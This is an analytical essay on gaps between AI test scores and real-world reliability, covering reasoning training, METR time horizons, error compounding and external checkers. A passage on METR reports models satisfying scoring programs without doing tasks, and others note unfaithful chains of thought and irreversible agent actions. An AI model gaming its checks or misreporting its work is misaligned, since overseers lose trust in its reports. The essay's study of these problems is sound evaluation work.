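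This account predicts large gains where a model can derive or check an answer in text, patchy gains in skills that nobody rewards, and no new facts. Much of the evidence fits. Reasoning training helped DeepSeek-R1 classify games but not Reddit posts, and more reasoning effort did not change recall of share prices and lottery numbers. R1 also gained about half as much at naming the causes of a machine's output as at running the machine. This fits the account because naming causes is an unusual task to train on, even though software could mark it just as easily.

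Other results show that the account is too simple. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts they have already stored. This is consistent with the formula, because a habit such as listing related facts may succeed more often than answering at once. So we should predict only that reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Similarly, a two-step question about stored facts becomes easier once the model has written down the first step.

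Reasoning training can also greatly improve skills it does not directly reward. OpenAI's o3 was much better than GPT-4.1 at judging the steps of proofs, although reasoning training mostly rewards final answers. Judging a proof may use many of the same habits as solving a problem, which would explain the large improvement. It is harder to predict which skills are similar enough to problem-solving to benefit.

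Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary either. The s1.1 model learned without it, by imitating a small set of reasoning texts written by another model, and still outscored R1 on the friends puzzle. Some of the benefit must come from writing at length, which lets a model use its earlier results as input. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that scores varied between versions of a problem to the same extent in models trained with and without reinforcement learning.

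R1's swings are the hardest result to explain on this account. The puzzle takes one line to solve, and it resembles the mathematics problems on which developers reward models. If reasoning training had taught R1 to derive such answers, the number of friends Alice has would not affect how often it solves the puzzle.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

Researchers disagree about what the gains mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". The text they write works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a plausible solution easier to predict without recording how the model reached it. Kambhampati thinks models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming because answers there are clearly right or wrong, which makes them convenient training signals.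 On his view, the models need only absorb enough examples of what good steps look like. This would explain why R1 handles some numbers and not others.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would" and dismissed an earlier Apple study, which found that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles. He attributes those failures to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't share it. He can also cite the open mathematical problem that a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026. However, his claim about the Apple results concerns his own employer's models, and the article describes no independent repeat of the tests.

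Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns whether a model's written reasoning faithfully records how it reached its answer. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones without harming its performance on a formal task. Another group found that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning, and a third found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had almost no effect on the answers. These results are good reasons not to read a chain of thought as an explanation, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model has a reliable method. A student's scratch paper can also include lines that don't affect the answer, and a calculator has a reliable method but gives no explanation.

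Changing the numbers in a problem directly tests whether a model is using a method or recalling a solution. On school mathematics, the strongest models lose only a point or two when the numbers change. That is hard to explain if they mostly retrieve remembered solutions, unless they have seen so many examples that nearly every version resembles one. On the puzzles about Alice's friends, the open models of early 2025 failed in the way Kambhampati's view would predict. Nezhurina and colleagues did not test models as recent as GPT-5.5, so their results don't contradict Bubeck's claim about newer models. Testing that claim now would require new puzzles, because theirs have been published.

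## What do these gaps imply for forecasts of reliability?

DeepSeek-R1's score on the puzzle about Alice's friends varied so much with the numbers in the question that its average poorly predicted its score on some versions. A forecast of reliability therefore has to predict the average success rate, how much that rate varies between tasks that ought to be equivalent, and how long a task can get before the rate drops below a chosen level. Gaps make these predictions harder because testers often measure one ability, such as explaining a concept, while users depend on another.

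### From test scores to use

Suppose a model explains a share *e* of concepts correctly, misapplies a share *c* of the ones it can explain, and correctly applies a share *u* of the others. Its success rate in use is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*u*.

If *e* is 95%, *c* is 20% and *u* is 50%, the model succeeds 78.5% of the time. Now suppose its successor explains 99% of the concepts. If *c* is still 20%, the success rate in use is 79.7%, and users will hardly notice the difference. If *c* has fallen to 4%, the rate is 95.5%. The exam score is 99% in both cases, so a forecaster who has only the exam score can't tell which success rate to expect.

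Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed five times out of five on only 3% of them. If only the mixed third had that 50% chance, it would do so on about 34%. The model could be quite useful to someone who knew in advance which tasks it always gets right.

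Some developers now publish a measure of repeated success. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports. Its accuracy on a single attempt must then lie between 62.5% and 92.5%. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would be 91%, which would make the model look far more dependable.

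### Errors over fifty steps

Long tasks give a model many chances to go wrong. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, *k* the share of errors that a check catches and repairs, and *n* the number of steps. If any remaining error ruins the task, the success rate is

(1 − ε(1 − *k*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

A model that makes errors on 5% of steps and doesn't check its work completes a 50-step task 8% of the time. If it checks its work and catches 80% of the errors, the error rate falls to 1% per step and it succeeds 60% of the time. If it catches only 30%, the error rate falls to 3.5% and it succeeds 17% of the time.

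The same checker could produce both results. Suppose it catches 80% of careless slips but no mistakes that come from a false belief it shares with the writer. If five-eighths of the errors come from shared false beliefs, it catches 30% overall. A tester who measured it only on careless slips, or on errors made by a different model, would report 80%.

Repeating a check helps little when the checker shares the beliefs that caused the errors. If the errors are all slips and the second check is independent of the first, the error rate per step falls to 0.2% and the success rate rises from 60% to 90%. If five-eighths of the errors come from shared beliefs, the second check raises the success rate only from 17% to 20%. A check's independence from the work therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Tsui's experiments on self-correction suggest that the overlap between the errors a model makes and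 the errors it misses when checking is often large.

Checks can also introduce errors. If the check that catches 80% of errors also makes the model spoil one in 100 correct steps, the success rate falls from 60% to 37%.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the whole task fail. In real tasks, a model can sometimes recover, as when a program crashes and reveals an earlier mistake. Still, the assumptions yield the testable prediction that, whatever the error rate, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time should be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With 1% errors per step, the two lengths are about 69 and 22 steps, and with 3.5% they are about 19 and 6. If some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length, the ratio is larger.

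### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures those two lengths in human working time. It pays experts to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

The 50% time horizon is *h*, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter duration at which the curve passes through 80%. The 50% horizon is 4<sup>1/β</sup> times as long as the 80% horizon, so a flatter curve means a larger ratio. Both horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and the model usually works for a fraction of that time.

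In the next table, the figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo's 2025 summary in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The first three rows use METR's original task set, and the last two use a larger set it adopted in January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
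| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 4 h | at least 4 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon did not shrink between o3 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The ratio for Mythos Preview is unknown because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the 50% figure is a lower bound. All the known ratios are above 3.1, the ratio that a constant error rate per step would produce, so such an error rate can't fully explain them. Tasks of the same length also differ in whether the model can do them at all, as GPT-5's three thirds show.

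Part of the widening may be an artefact of how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) notes that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. When a new model starts to succeed at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. A count of failures on tasks shorter than half an hour would be better evidence of reliability than a point on the curve.

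The curve gives strange results when extrapolated to 99% success. It puts GPT-5's horizon at about 30 seconds and Opus 4.5's at about 7 seconds, though Opus 4.5 is the stronger model. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar, but the widening ratio is some reason to doubt this.

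The 50% figures are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, although neither model had changed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 later fell to about 12 hours, and Lee (2026) gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Cheating adds another source of uncertainty. METR looks for runs in which a model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to score them. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it counted such runs. For a user, cheating is worse than an ordinary failure because it looks like a success.

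In November 2026, METR replaced the tasks again, with a set that has much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

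### Extrapolating the trend

Many forecasters simply extend such lines. Naam, who disagrees with them, describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

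Those who extrapolate from past progress can point out that cautious forecasts have done badly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that forecasts of software engineering made in January felt "much too conservative" within weeks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its researchers had not expected models to reach roughly Astra's level without written reasoning until the end of the decade. Nothing in the last three years of data suggests that capability on well-specified tasks is about to level off.

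The trend may even be getting steeper. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. But METR's estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warned that it may overstate real gains. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it.

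### Doubts about the 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that models' time horizons are far shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and that even the 80% figures are easy to overinterpret because software scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires coordination with others. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce. That goes too far, because a model that can't do a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to do a messy one. But his objections apply to treating the time horizon as a measure of reliability, and METR agrees with much of this. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

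From work inside AI companies, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this difference comes from how the two sides measure time, because METR's human times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the predicted horizons by ten to allow for this still leaves them three to four times too long.

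The underlying OpenAI figures appear in *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can draw a curve like METR's through each month's two figures, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length.

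| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |
| Ratio | 4 | 8 |

On this rough estimate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete half the time grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time grew by about a quarter. This is only suggestive, because such a curve fits any two points exactly and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. It matches Naam's conclusion that the 80% horizon in real work has grown slowly. According to OpenAI, as relayed in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the figures understate the progress.

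In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, the research group that publishes the capabilities index. None of the models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work, though the index may still predict which of two models will do better.

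### Dependable agents

The studies above mostly measure how often a model succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures four aspects of reliability separately from average success: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little. Larger models generally did better on three of the four aspects but were often less consistent from run to run. They may vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task, but this is a guess. The study covers two benchmarks and dates from February 2026, so it can't show whether models released since then follow the same pattern.

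Its results on confidence are relevant to the gap between doing a task and checking the result. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to trust. The study warns that better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can identify its likely failures.

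*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes work that uses an agent's confidence to control what it does, so that when it is uncertain it looks something up, declines the task or asks a person. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks and delivers 80% of its successes. If it also holds back 80% of its failures, 80% of the work it delivers will be good. If it holds back only 30% of its failures, the share is 53%, barely better than the 50% it would deliver with no filter.

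### Closure, persistence and selective closure

If the gaps close as models improve, the conditional error rate *c* falls along with exam errors, and test scores become a good guide to performance in use. Whether models can then check their own work depends on how the gaps close. If producing and checking come to draw on the same knowledge, a model will miss many of its own mistakes. Over 50 steps, a model that errs on 1% of steps and has no useful check succeeds 60% of the time, the same as a model that errs on 5% of steps and has a check that catches 80% of those errors. Models would need outside checks less, but only outside checks could catch the errors that remain. Models would tend to become reliable first on easier tasks and on subjects that the training data covers well.

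If the gaps persist, scores on explaining and recognising will keep rising faster than success in use, and forecasts based on those scores will be too optimistic. Forecasters would have to test each new model on the ability users need, with fresh items. Self-checking would help only where a model checks better than it produces and rarely makes the same mistakes in both. Users could also rearrange work to use the stronger ability, for example by asking GPT 5.4 to judge a proposed basketball score instead of supplying one. The first dependable uses would be those that need only the stronger ability or where someone else already checks the result.

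Wei's verifier's law predicts selective closure, in which gaps close mainly where developers can reward the weaker ability. If so, test scores would predict performance in real use well for mathematics and for code with good tests, but poorly for research planning or advice. METR's November results fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that involves judging rather than producing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

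OpenAI's breakdown by type of task is harder to reconcile with a simple version of this scenario. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. This order would be surprising if checkable tasks always became dependable first, because engineers can test code by running it, but no program can test whether a message to colleagues is good.

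This may be because the coding tasks are longer or depend on knowledge of a large private codebase, or because the standard for a successful message is lower. Verifiability also probably affects how fast models improve at a task more than how well they do it at a given moment, and a single set of success rates can't show improvement over time. Even at the best of these rates, models leave one monitoring task in five unfinished or wrong.

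### Letting tools do the checking

Perhaps the gaps matter little if something other than the model checks its work. A program that runs tests or a formal proof checker doesn't depend on the model's understanding. A model that is unreliable at each attempt can then still deliver reliable results by trying until the checker accepts one.

The most impressive example comes from mathematics. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the formal language Lean. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody could carefully read 17.4 million lines, but Lean can verify each one. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the statement it proves is really the Riemann hypothesis. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether Claude can judge informal proofs.

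Retrieval does something similar for facts. A model that recognises a basketball score but can't state it only has to look it up. The open models that struggled to combine facts from memory answered every two-step question correctly once the facts were in the prompt. If most of a system's errors come from poor recall, a search tool could remove them without any change to the model.

The benefit depends first on how much of the task the tool can check. In the 50-step example, if a perfect checker covers 45 steps and the model does the other five unchecked, the success rate is 77%. If the checker covers only 25 steps, the rate is 28%, which is lower than with a self-check that covers every step and catches 80% of errors.

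A checker also can't supply a missing ability. With a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would eventually complete the one-third of METR's tasks on which its results were mixed, and its success rate on tasks of about two hours would rise from about a half to about two-thirds. It would still fail on the remaining third. The checker would reveal those failures, which is valuable, but someone would still have to complete those tasks.

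Other failures arise before the checker or search tool can help. A model has to recognize that it needs to look something up, and it may then fail to use what it finds, as happened when Saxena and colleagues gave models a correct table of characters' beliefs. Someone also has to specify what counts as correct. That often takes a few lines for a theorem, but for office software it may take longer than writing the program, and there is no such specification for a useful research proposal. According to TechRadar's account of the OpenAI data, work that appears complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

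Some actions can't be undone, so a check on the final result comes too late if the agent has already deleted a customer's records or sent a confidential file to the wrong person. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. It also points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An 80% horizon counts every failure the same, so two agents with the same horizon could do very different amounts of damage.
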